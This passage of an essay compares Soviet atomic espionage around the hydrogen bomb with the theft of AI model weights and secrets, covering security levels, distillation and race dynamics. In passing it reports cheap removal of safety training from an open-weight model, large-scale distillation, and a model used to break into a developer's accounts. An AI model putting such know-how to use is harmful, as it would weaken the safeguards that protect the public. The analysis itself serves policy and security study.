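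It is harder to say what Truman would have done if the first Soviet test had come a year or two later, as it probably would have without espionage. During 1950, American physicists found that Teller's design would not work. Hans Bethe later said that they could have done the calculations sooner, because the data were available. In a later debate, the bomb might therefore have looked much less promising. But the physicists did those calculations because Truman had made the bomb a priority, and without the Soviet test they might not have done them. By late 1950, Truman would also have been deciding during the Korean War, when restraint would have been even less popular.

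### The order of March 1950

Truman's January order told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue developing every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb, according to Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997). The order was milder than people often remember, because it allowed more research but did not commit the country to making a hydrogen bomb.

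Then the public heard about Fuchs, and newspapers reported that he might have given the Soviets information about the hydrogen bomb as well. Officials had good reason to fear this, because in April 1946 he had attended a secret conference at Los Alamos where Teller and his colleagues reviewed everything they knew about the weapon. In February 1950 General Herbert Loper, a military adviser on atomic weapons, wrote that the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. The Joint Chiefs then asked for an all-out programme, and on 10 March Truman approved preparations for production.

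Hirsch and Mathews conclude in *The H-Bomb* (1990) that the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" this second order. The sequence of events supports their conclusion, since the military had asked for the bomb in January without assuming that the Soviets were ahead, and the main new information in February was about Fuchs. Teller also thought Fuchs had an important influence on the decision.

The military might have asked for production later even without the scare over Fuchs, but by the summer the case for it would have been weaker, because the bomb then seemed to need an impossible amount of rare fuel. The scare got the order to prepare for production approved before Truman's officials knew that.

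### Why the classical Super failed

Teller's first concept, later called the classical Super, was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. The bomb would heat the nearest deuterium until it fused, and the heat from that fusion would ignite the next part, and so on down the cylinder.

An atomic bomb is not hot enough to ignite pure deuterium. Teller's group planned to add tritium, a form of hydrogen with two neutrons, which fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature and would help ignite the rest. But tritium is very rare in nature, and a reactor that makes it has fewer neutrons left for making plutonium. Each neutron can produce one atom of either, and a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom. In practice, making a kilogram of tritium reduces plutonium output by about 70 kg, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Early in 1950 the mathematicians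 Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed.

Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the deuterium did ignite, the reaction would probably die out, because the burning deuterium would lose heat faster than it produced it. The reaction might have kept going if deuterium nuclei had fused two or three times as readily as the measurements showed, but new measurements the following year made the prospects even worse.

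In January 1951 Ulam suggested solving the problem by using the force of an atomic explosion to compress a separate mass of fuel before it burned. Compressed fuel keeps its heat better, partly because less energy goes into filling its smaller volume with radiation. Teller improved the idea by compressing the fuel with the atomic bomb's radiation, which arrives before the blast. They described both methods in a joint report that March. All modern hydrogen bombs use this two-stage design, usually called the Teller–Ulam design.

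Fuchs had unknowingly contributed to the new design. In May 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann applied for a patent on a device in which radiation from an atomic bomb would heat and compress a little deuterium and tritium, to help ignite the classical Super. The Americans used a version of this device in a test called George, planned as part of Truman's hydrogen bomb programme, which Fuchs's arrest had helped to enlarge. In Goncharov's account, preparing for George helped lead Teller to the new design.

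### What the Soviets learned about the Super

The Soviets had known about the Super since 1945. That September, Goncharov writes, Soviet intelligence obtained an outline of the design and data on how tritium lowers the ignition temperature, three and a half years before anyone published the data. The next month the Australian physicist Marcus Oliphant said publicly that scientists could now make a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used on Japan. Beria had an agent ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr answered that a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". His answer did not entirely reassure the leaders of the Soviet project, but it encouraged them to concentrate on the atomic bomb. A small group under Khariton's prewar collaborator Yakov Zeldovich began studying fusion in June 1946.

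On 13 March 1948, Fuchs handed over much more in London. Vladimir Barkovsky, the Soviet intelligence officer who collected the documents, said at a 1996 conference that they covered the radiation device and showed sketches of the patent (De Geer, *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, 2018). Barkovsky had an interest in claiming credit for his intelligence service, but Wellerstein and Geist report that declassified Soviet documents confirm that Fuchs gave Moscow a very detailed account of American work up to 1946, including his own work with von Neumann.

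The Soviet leadership responded by setting up two groups, as Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Only Zeldovich's group received the stolen material. The physicist Igor Tamm led the other group, and his student Andrei Sakharov soon proposed a different bomb, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a fission core, all surrounded by ordinary explosives. His colleagues called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. Teller had thought of a similar design in 1946, but there is no evidence that Sakharov knew about it.

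This allows a rare comparison between scientists who had access to stolen information and scientists who did not. Zeldovich's group, which had access, studied the Tube, the Soviet version of the classical Super, and concluded only by 1953 that it was a dead end, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb*. The Americans had reached the same conclusion about three years earlier. Sakharov's idea, which came from Tamm's group, became the first Soviet bomb to use fusion on a large scale. The comparison is imperfect because Tamm's group began by checking Zeldovich's calculations, so it was not completely cut off from what he knew. Even so, the main thing Fuchs told the Soviets about the hydrogen bomb sent some of their best physicists in the wrong direction.

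### Bethe and Teller on the value of Fuchs's information

In 1952 Bethe and Teller began arguing about the value of the 1946 hydrogen bomb plan that Fuchs had given the Soviets. In a secret history of the American programme, Bethe wrote that every important point of the plan had turned out to be wrong, and that the Soviets would have wasted a lot of effort if they had followed it. Teller replied that the old and new designs were not so different, and that Fuchs had worked on radiation implosion himself. They also had political reasons to disagree. If Fuchs had given away something valuable, Oppenheimer and the others who opposed the hydrogen bomb had wasted an American lead, but if the plan was a failure, they had been right to be sceptical.

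Bethe was right about the classical Super, but he understated the importance of the patent. From March 1948 the Soviets had a drawing of a device that used radiation to squeeze fusion fuel, a central part of the two-stage bomb. They took about six years to get from the drawing to the two-stage bomb, while the Americans, who had the same drawing, took nearly five.

De Geer blames the delay on attachment to favourite designs, Teller's to the Super and Sakharov's to the Sloika. Goncharov rejects the idea that either country missed an opportunity. He thinks the physics was too complicated for anyone to develop Fuchs's proposal until mathematical modelling had improved. The two explanations are more compatible than they seem, because a drawing of part of the solution was of little use to designers who did not yet know that they needed it. Teller gave up the Super only when calculations showed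 that it would fail, and he accepted Ulam's idea within weeks. In Moscow, too, the breakthrough came as the designers were running into the limits of the Sloika.

Goncharov concludes in *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) that espionage helped the early Soviet theoretical work but that many important ideas were independent. That seems fair. The patent may have helped Zeldovich in 1954, but nobody has shown that it did. He had seen the stolen material, and colleagues credited him, among others, with the two-stage idea.

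### Stalin's decrees

The Soviet scientists working on the hydrogen bomb met at Khariton's laboratory in the summer of 1949. They concluded that the bomb was probably possible but would take a lot of work, and recommended that Beria go ahead. Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test, and he did not act until five months after it succeeded.

Truman's announcement changed this. According to Holloway, Beria asked Kurchatov and others to draft two decrees as soon as the news appeared, one on the bomb and one on the production of lithium-6, a light metal that turns into tritium inside an exploding bomb, so that most of the tritium doesn't have to be made in advance. Stalin received the decrees in late February and signed them immediately. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the bomb would be difficult and expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans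 would have it.

Beria would surely have returned to the recommendation eventually. He had two groups working on the problem, and the successful atomic test had freed people to help them. The announcement probably brought the decrees forward by months rather than years. It also gave him a public commitment by the American president, which his spies could not provide and which he had no reason to suspect was a trap.

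This does not mean that American restraint would have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb, as most of Oppenheimer's committee had hoped. Sakharov, who was working on the bomb at the time but took no part in decisions at that level, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen an American decision to hold back as a trick or a sign of weakness. His opinion fits what is known of Stalin, who had wanted his own atomic bomb whatever Truman said. Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have been a better test of Soviet intentions, because it relied on detecting explosions instead of trusting Stalin.

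### The tests of 1952 to 1955

Both countries tested bombs that used fusion within four years of the decisions:

| Date | Test | Country | Yield (millions of tons of TNT) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike | United States | About 10 | Two-stage, with liquid deuterium |
| 12 August 1953 | RDS-6s | Soviet Union | 0.4 | Sloika |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo | United States | 15 | Two-stage, with solid fuel |
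| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 | Soviet Union | 1.6 | Two-stage, with solid fuel |

The transcript of Holloway's interview gives 50 million tons for Bravo, but that was the yield of a Soviet test in 1961.

Which country was ahead in 1953 depended on whether the measure was explosive power or a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Mike was far more powerful than anything the Soviets had, but it weighed about 80 tons, mostly because of the equipment that kept the deuterium cold, and no aircraft could carry it. The Sloika weighed about 4.5 tons and fitted into the casing of the first Soviet atomic bomb. Four days before the Sloika was tested, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb.

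American physicists disagreed with him. A panel led by Bethe analysed dust from the test and concluded that it was a large atomic bomb with some help from fusion. About 80% of its energy came from fission, but that was also true of Mike, as Wellerstein and Geist point out, so that is a poor reason not to call the Sloika a hydrogen bomb. Its real weakness was that ordinary explosives could not compress a much larger version. By mid-1954 its designers knew that they would struggle to get a yield of more than a million tons from a bomb that would fit in an aircraft, unless they used a lot of tritium.

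Soviet designers had the two-stage idea soon after the American Bravo test. Their first sketch put an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and a Sloika at the other, so they seem to have reached the new design partly by looking for a better way to compress the Sloika. RDS-37, their first two-stage bomb, needed about a quarter as much nuclear material as the largest planned Sloika. They set it to explode at half its full power.

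### Whether the test debris revealed the American design

Hirsch and Mathews suggest that test debris may have been another source for the Soviet two-stage bomb. When an explosion strongly compresses fusion fuel, it fills a small space with neutrons. Uranium nuclei there absorb several neutrons each and become heavy elements that hardly exist in nature. American scientists discovered two of these elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from Mike. A physicist who found such elements in dust from a test could infer that the fuel had been highly compressed, and Bethe called compression the "key to the whole business".

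Bethe thought in the 1980s that the Soviets had probably learned it this way. The three years between Mike and RDS-37 seemed to him about the right time for them to analyse the dust, understand it and build a bomb. He also said British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea from Soviet debris the Americans had given them. Before the Mike test, Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had wanted to delay it, partly because the Soviets might learn from the debris. The US Air Force memo *Detection and Identification of IVY (Mike)*, from August 1952, examined whether dust collected far from the explosion could be used to identify the weapon.

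The British story shows that debris can reveal a design to people with good samples, which the Soviets lacked. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues wrote in a top-secret 1955 report, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, that a thorough analysis needed about 50 microcuries of radioactive material. Soviet scientists had collected about half a microcurie from Mike, and not until months after the explosion.

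Soviet scientists did better in 1954, when aircraft with filters flew a total of 390,000 km over the Soviet Union and China and picked up dust from several American tests, including Bravo. Kurchatov's team measured uranium-237, which forms when a very fast neutron from fusion knocks another neutron out of uranium-238, and compared it with barium-140, an ordinary product of fission. The ratio was 0.16 for an ordinary Soviet atomic bomb, 4.6 for the Sloika and between 0.9 and 1.9 for the three American bombs they studied most closely. These ratios clearly showed that the American bombs used fusion.

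But the team concluded that all three bombs resembled the Sloika, when in fact they were two-stage bombs. The report does not mention a separate second stage or strong compression. It is dated February 1955, long after Sakharov and Zeldovich had started on the two-stage design. Even if the debris contained evidence of how the American bomb worked, the analysts had not recognised it.

In November 1955, Kurchatov, Khariton and two other officials wrote to the Soviet leadership asking to test "a new principle of atomic implosion". They said they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, but that the Americans probably had, judging by the power of their explosions. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviets found the idea themselves. The scientists might have played down what they learned from the Americans to get more credit, but Stalin was dead and they had little reason to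 hide a Soviet detection success from their own leaders. Together, the letter and the report make it unlikely that the Soviets learned the design from the debris.

The American tests still helped Soviet designers by showing that a better method existed, since an explosion of 15 million tons was far beyond anything a Sloika could produce. That could have encouraged them to look for it, much as Hiroshima had led Stalin to fund the atomic bomb. Kurchatov and Khariton's remark about the power of the American explosions suggests that they saw it this way.

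### Four triggers of escalation

Washington and Moscow were reacting to four kinds of news in these years, and only two of them came from spying:

| News | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has tested a bomb | The Americans detect the Soviet atomic test in September 1949 | Washington debates the hydrogen bomb |
| The rival has had a spy | Britain arrests Fuchs in February 1950 | Truman orders preparations for production |
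| Stolen information shows what the rival is working on | Fuchs's documents reach Moscow in 1948 | The Soviets set up two research groups |
| The rival announces a programme | Truman's announcement of January 1950 | Stalin signs two decrees |

A rival's test had a strong effect only when the other side could tell what it was. Mike was the most powerful explosion in history up to that time, yet Moscow paid it fairly little attention. A 1953 memo to Malenkov said the test had probably involved fusion but gave no yield. Bravo had a much greater effect, partly because Soviet aircraft were ready for it.

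Stolen information had the weakest effect on how much either government was willing to spend. Moscow knew about the Super for more than four years before Stalin approved a full programme. It had reacted in much the same way to the British report of 1941. Setting up a few research groups is a cheap response to a report that might be wrong, as the one about the Super was.

The discovery of a spy worked differently, because the Americans had to guess what Fuchs had given away and what the Soviets had done with it. Loper assumed something close to the worst. An accurate assessment would have been less frightening, because the American design that Fuchs had given away did not work, but the Americans did not yet know that.

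Truman had more control over his announcement than over any of the other triggers. He could have given the January order in secret, as Stalin did a month later, and Beria might then have taken longer to answer the scientists' recommendation. But American newspapers had been discussing the bomb since the leak in November, and Truman's refusal to comment would probably have convinced Moscow that he was building it.

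## How much time stolen AI models could save a rival

Fuchs could give the Soviet Union drawings but no plutonium, so it still had to spend years building mines and reactors. Someone who steals from an AI company might get a finished model. A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Developers also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training models better or more cheaply. To train and run models, they also need chips and power, which are together called compute.

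Algorithmic secrets resemble the design reports that Fuchs and Hall passed on, and compute resembles uranium and reactors. Nothing in atomic espionage closely resembles model weights.

### Stealing the finished model

Nunn May gave the Soviets samples of uranium, but far too little for a bomb. To match the theft of weights, he would have had to hand over a working bomb that they could copy as often as they liked at almost no cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a thief with the weights can run and adapt the model without doing any more research. Stolen weights also need less checking. Khariton's group had to redo the American calculations, but a thief can see within minutes whether the model works, although a hidden flaw could take longer to find.

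The developer also loses control of how people use the model. It can ban a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but not a thief who runs the model on their own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the same problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars.

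Open-weight models also limit what a thief can gain, since nobody needs to steal a model that is no better than a free one. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at certain tasks. A thief who has chips but does no research would gain only the best secret model's advantage over the best free one.

### How far compute limits a thief

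Chips can't be copied the way a model can, so a thief has to buy, rent or make them, much as Stalin had to find uranium. But a shortage of chips is less limiting, because a thief with half as many can still run half as many copies of the model, as long as there are enough for one copy, whereas half a critical mass of fissile material isn't enough for a bomb.

Suppose one copy of a model needs 16 chips to run, to use an invented number. A thief with 10,000 chips could then run 625 copies, while a developer with a million chips could run 62,500. The thief could not serve hundreds of millions of customers, but 625 copies might be plenty for a government that wants to search other countries' software for weaknesses.

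Training a successor is harder. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a thief trying to match next year's model by training in the same way would need about five times the compute used for this year's. Chips may also be easier to control than uranium. Groves failed to corner uranium because miners could find it in many countries, but only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. But a chip can be reused to train many models, while a bomb uses up its plutonium.

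DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example of how much a company can do with little compute. In early 2025 its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, although they took about a tenth of the compute to train. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one model, but this left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. So even a very efficient rival needed a lot of chips, and it would need more to keep up with the leader. A shortage of chips does little to stop a well-funded thief from running a stolen model, but it can stop the thief from keeping up.

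### What algorithmic secrets are worth

A very small secret can be valuable. In 1940 Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and graphite were mixed uniformly, and they calculated that these would need enriched uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). The Soviet physicists then almost immediately thought of spacing lumps of uranium through the graphite, which was the right arrangement. They still had to wait until 1946 for enough uranium to build such a reactor.

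Algorithmic secrets can be just as compact. Experts at a RAND workshop in 2025 said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief can often test a stolen method on a small model before paying for a large one, whereas nobody could test the main principle of an atomic bomb by setting off a small one. A better training method can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while a bomb design describes one weapon. The method keeps its value until something better replaces it or other researchers find it too, which may take weeks or years.

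One early argument comparing AI with atomic espionage, made in 2021, was that the value of stolen ideas depends on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that developers can build very powerful AI mainly by making existing kinds of model larger. If that is true, a rival that is behind mostly lacks chips and money, and AI has no secret comparable to implosion. Spying would matter most if progress depended on a few abstract breakthroughs that are easy to write down. Even under the scaling hypothesis, spies could help with engineering and the choice of data. They would find it harder to pass on research taste, the sense of which projects are worth trying, because people learn it mostly by working with good researchers.

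One early objection was that this comparison neglected AI's commercial uses. The reply was that commerce makes theft more tempting, since company employees can expect more money and lighter punishment than wartime spies could. A bigger problem is that the argument dealt mainly with ideas and know-how. If scaling matters most, finished weights become more worth stealing, because producing them takes compute that the rival lacks.

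Scaling doesn't make ideas worthless either, because better methods let a rival do more with the chips it has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or cut it to about a third each year. Combined with the fivefold growth in training compute, this made models' effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. They do not estimate how much time a theft would save, but their figures allow a rough calculation:

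share of progress from algorithms = log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.4

A rival that is a year behind in both algorithms and compute would gain about 40% of a year, or five months, by stealing every secret the leader has. It would still be seven months behind. If it had only a tenth of the leader's compute, it would need about two years' worth of algorithmic progress to make up the difference.

The estimate is probably too high. Much of the progress before 2023 came from published methods, which a rival could use without stealing anything, and a thief may not be able to use every method as well as its inventors. But the estimate would be too low if algorithms now improve faster than they did then.

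Ord guesses that even if an AI developer were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough, leaving them "only just behind". The atomic record is better evidence that secrets leak quickly than that leaks keep rivals close behind. By Ord's account, spies told Moscow in 1943 that plutonium could be used in a bomb, but the Soviet Union took another six years to test one. He also calculates that scientific work, the only part a leaked idea can replace, made up 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

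### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Atomic espionage probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and in AI the same amount of time could make a much larger difference. One measure of a model's ability is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. If task length doubles every four months, a 12-month lead is three doublings, or a factor of eight, and a 24-month lead is six doublings, or a factor of 64. When the leader's best model can do 32-hour tasks, a rival 12 months behind can do four-hour tasks, and one 24 months behind can do 30-minute tasks.

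These factors depend heavily on the assumed pace. If task length doubled every seven months, they would be only about 3 and 11.

Suppose a rival 12 months behind steals the leader's weights once. The table below assumes that the rival has enough chips to run the stolen model, that each developer's figure keeps doubling every four months, and that the stolen model does not help the rival's own research. The starting figure of 32 hours is invented.

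| Months after the theft | Leader's best model (hours) | Rival's own best model (hours) | Stolen model (hours) | Rival's gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 | 32 | 8 times |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 32 | 4 times |
| 8 | 128 | 16 | 32 | 2 times |
| 12 | 256 | 32 | 32 | None |

A rival that is 12 months behind the leader draws level on the day it steals the leader's model. A year later, the rival's own model is as good as the stolen one, and the rival is 12 months behind again. If it had started 24 months behind, the benefit would have lasted two years. A single theft is therefore most useful to the rivals that are furthest behind, as long as they have the chips to use the stolen model.

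The Soviet bomb, by contrast, kept its value. A copy of the Nagasaki bomb could still destroy a city in 1951, when the Americans had better bombs. A stolen model can also keep its value for some uses. If it is good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it stays good enough after the leader has built a better model. The table measures only the rival's position in the competition, so it understates this danger.

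### Continued access and AI-assisted research

A rival that can keep stealing models avoids most of this loss of value. If the leader in the example finishes a new model every four months and the rival steals each one immediately, the rival is never more than four months behind. If the leader discovers the thefts after a year and stops them, the rival still has a model 12 months ahead of its own work, so the advantage takes another year to disappear.

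Distillation gives a rival a weaker form of continued access without a break-in. The rival collects a leading model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on those answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected such claims. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but according to the same article, foreign companies have also bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

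Distillation works better if the rival can also see a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its answer. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move this reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

The nearest atomic parallel to distilling a model is collecting dust from a rival's bomb tests. Soviet scientists misread the dust from the American tests of 1954, but they had only what their aircraft could pick up. A company that distils a model can ask it as many questions as it can afford. It is still unclear how much distillation helps. Tom's Hardware describes its role in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's progress as speculation, and says their models were not quite as capable as the leading American ones.

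Stolen weights could also have a lasting effect by speeding up the rival's research. Suppose the stolen model lets the rival's researchers work twice as fast for as long as it is better than their own. They then make 12 months of progress in six months, at which point their own model is as good as the stolen one. After that they return to their normal pace, but they stay six months behind the leader instead of 12. In general:

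time saved = original lag × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the stolen model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, a rival that was 12 months behind saves two months. The rival keeps this gain after the stolen model is out of date.

Limited compute is one reason to expect a modest speed-up. The rival has to run the stolen model on chips it could have used for experiments, and more ideas are of little use if it lacks the chips to test them. The speed-up would also shrink as the rival's own model improved. But if AI comes to do most AI research, stolen weights would be worth much more, because the thief could use the model to do research as well as offer it as a product.

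### How well developers protect weights and secrets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security that most people in the field now use. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic criminals, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most attacks in which a state makes a moderate effort, and level 5 should withstand the most capable states even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them.

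In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3 and that reaching level 5 might take five years. Progress since then seems slow. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the companies at roughly level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. These are outsiders' estimates, and the companies don't publish enough for anyone to check them. But Anthropic itself doesn't claim that its ASL-3 security standard, which it says it has implemented, would stop state programmes that specifically target the company. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for level 5, came out only in May 2026.

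The known incidents have mostly exposed secrets. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had complained about security since before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own. Los Alamos gave its scientific staff similar freedom, which is partly why Fuchs and Hall learned so much. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached this code. OpenAI says that the code store contains no model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

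Human spying has also continued. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about AI on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Later that month the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences.

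In April 2026, a group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release. That is the closest outsiders are known to have come to a leading closed model. Using a model this way doesn't give anyone a copy of its weights, and the company can cut off access once it finds out.

Secrets have leaked more than weights, probably because a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods are also in documents, messages and employees' heads. Some methods also leak through what a company releases. Ord describes how the US Army removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of material that can stop a chain reaction, from the second release of the Smyth Report. Soviet readers compared the two versions and learned from the missing sentence that the problem was important. AI developers can't hide everything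 either, because a new product shows rivals what is possible.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting secrets from the most capable states might require isolated buildings, government vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. These measures would slow research, and few companies will want to adopt them unless their competitors do too. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". But in August 2026, OpenAI reportedly assigned a quarter of its production engineers to security.

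No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. Ladish thinks victims never detect most attacks by states, and the Army caught none of the spies at Los Alamos while they worked there. A developer might suspect a theft if a rival's models suddenly improved, but distillation or the rival's own research could produce the same improvement.

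## Theft, the number of leading AI developers and racing

A rival that steals a leading model can catch up for a while. Whether that makes AI more dangerous depends on what the leading developer would have done with its lead and how the rival behaves once it is close. Writers disagree about this, although several use the atomic bomb as evidence.

### Security to buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case for security in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of one to two years over China would give the United States a reasonable chance to develop very powerful AI safely. A developer with that lead could spend an extra six months on safety research at the most dangerous stage. If theft cut the lead to a month or two, the developer would have to rush, because even a few months could decide who has the military advantage.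 He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, since a rival far behind could immediately use it to build better models.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, Chinese spies steal the leading American model in February 2027. The American president adds military and intelligence staff to the developer's security team and authorises cyberattacks on the main Chinese developer, but these do little damage. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. Before the theft, Chinese leaders expect only one chance, so they must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be too well guarded. A developer known to be tightening its security might therefore prompt an earlier theft.

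Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a 10% slowdown, which he thinks is well worth accepting. A leader that is 12 months ahead and works at 90% of its normal speed loses a little over a month of its lead each year, far less than it could lose through a theft. At half speed, it would lose six months a year and have no lead left after two years. The LessWrong essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security good enough to stop states would slow research a lot, including safety research. Nobody has shown that a company could achieve such security while slowing its research by only 10%.

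Ord draws a different lesson from the spies at Los Alamos. Since key ideas may leak even from a laboratory like that, a developer can't count on having a lead when it needs one. He concludes that researchers must work on safety alongside other AI research instead of saving it for a pause near the end. This is good advice whether or not security improves, because a developer that follows it loses less if its lead disappears.

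### Spending the lead on speed

The argument for security depends on the leader using its extra time for caution, but the leader could also use that time to get further ahead. In *AI 2027*, the American developer has a lead of about six months in 2026 and does not slow down, but keeps its next model from the public and uses it to triple the pace of its algorithmic research. This is fiction, but its writers take the danger of AI very seriously, and they did not expect a lead alone to make a company careful.

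Secrecy may make matters worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks, and that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A government that cannot see a rival's progress may also assume the worst and speed up. On this view, Aschenbrenner's measures would help create the race he fears. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* also criticises him for not properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international collaboration.

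### A second power as a restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that a country could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others, or lose control of its AI while trying. They think rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, by hacking it or, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. If every government expects this, none should dare to try for dominance. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction.

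They therefore think trying to keep out every superpower would be a mistake. It could take years, would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and would make a rival more likely to attack. They want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

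This restraint depends on each government knowing roughly how far its rival has got. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but not a better training method, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Spying would help, so a government that broke in to steal a model could also be reassured by what it learned about the leader's work.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could affect safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so taking precautions makes it less likely to win. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works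 as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is happy for anyone to build a safe AI, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable one always wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and it chooses a safety level of 0.9. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. It will do so, since a 70% chance of success is better than a certain loss. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, at which point the runner-up would have to give up all precautions to win. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

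leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20% risk of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. This is Aschenbrenner's argument in its simplest form. If enmity were 0.5, a leader with the same 0.2 lead would choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk would be 60%.

The results are different if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety then accepts more risk in return for a small chance that the cut decides the race. In equilibrium, again up to a maximum of 1, every team chooses:

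safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The table gives the probability of disaster when capability varies between 0 and 2, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
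| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

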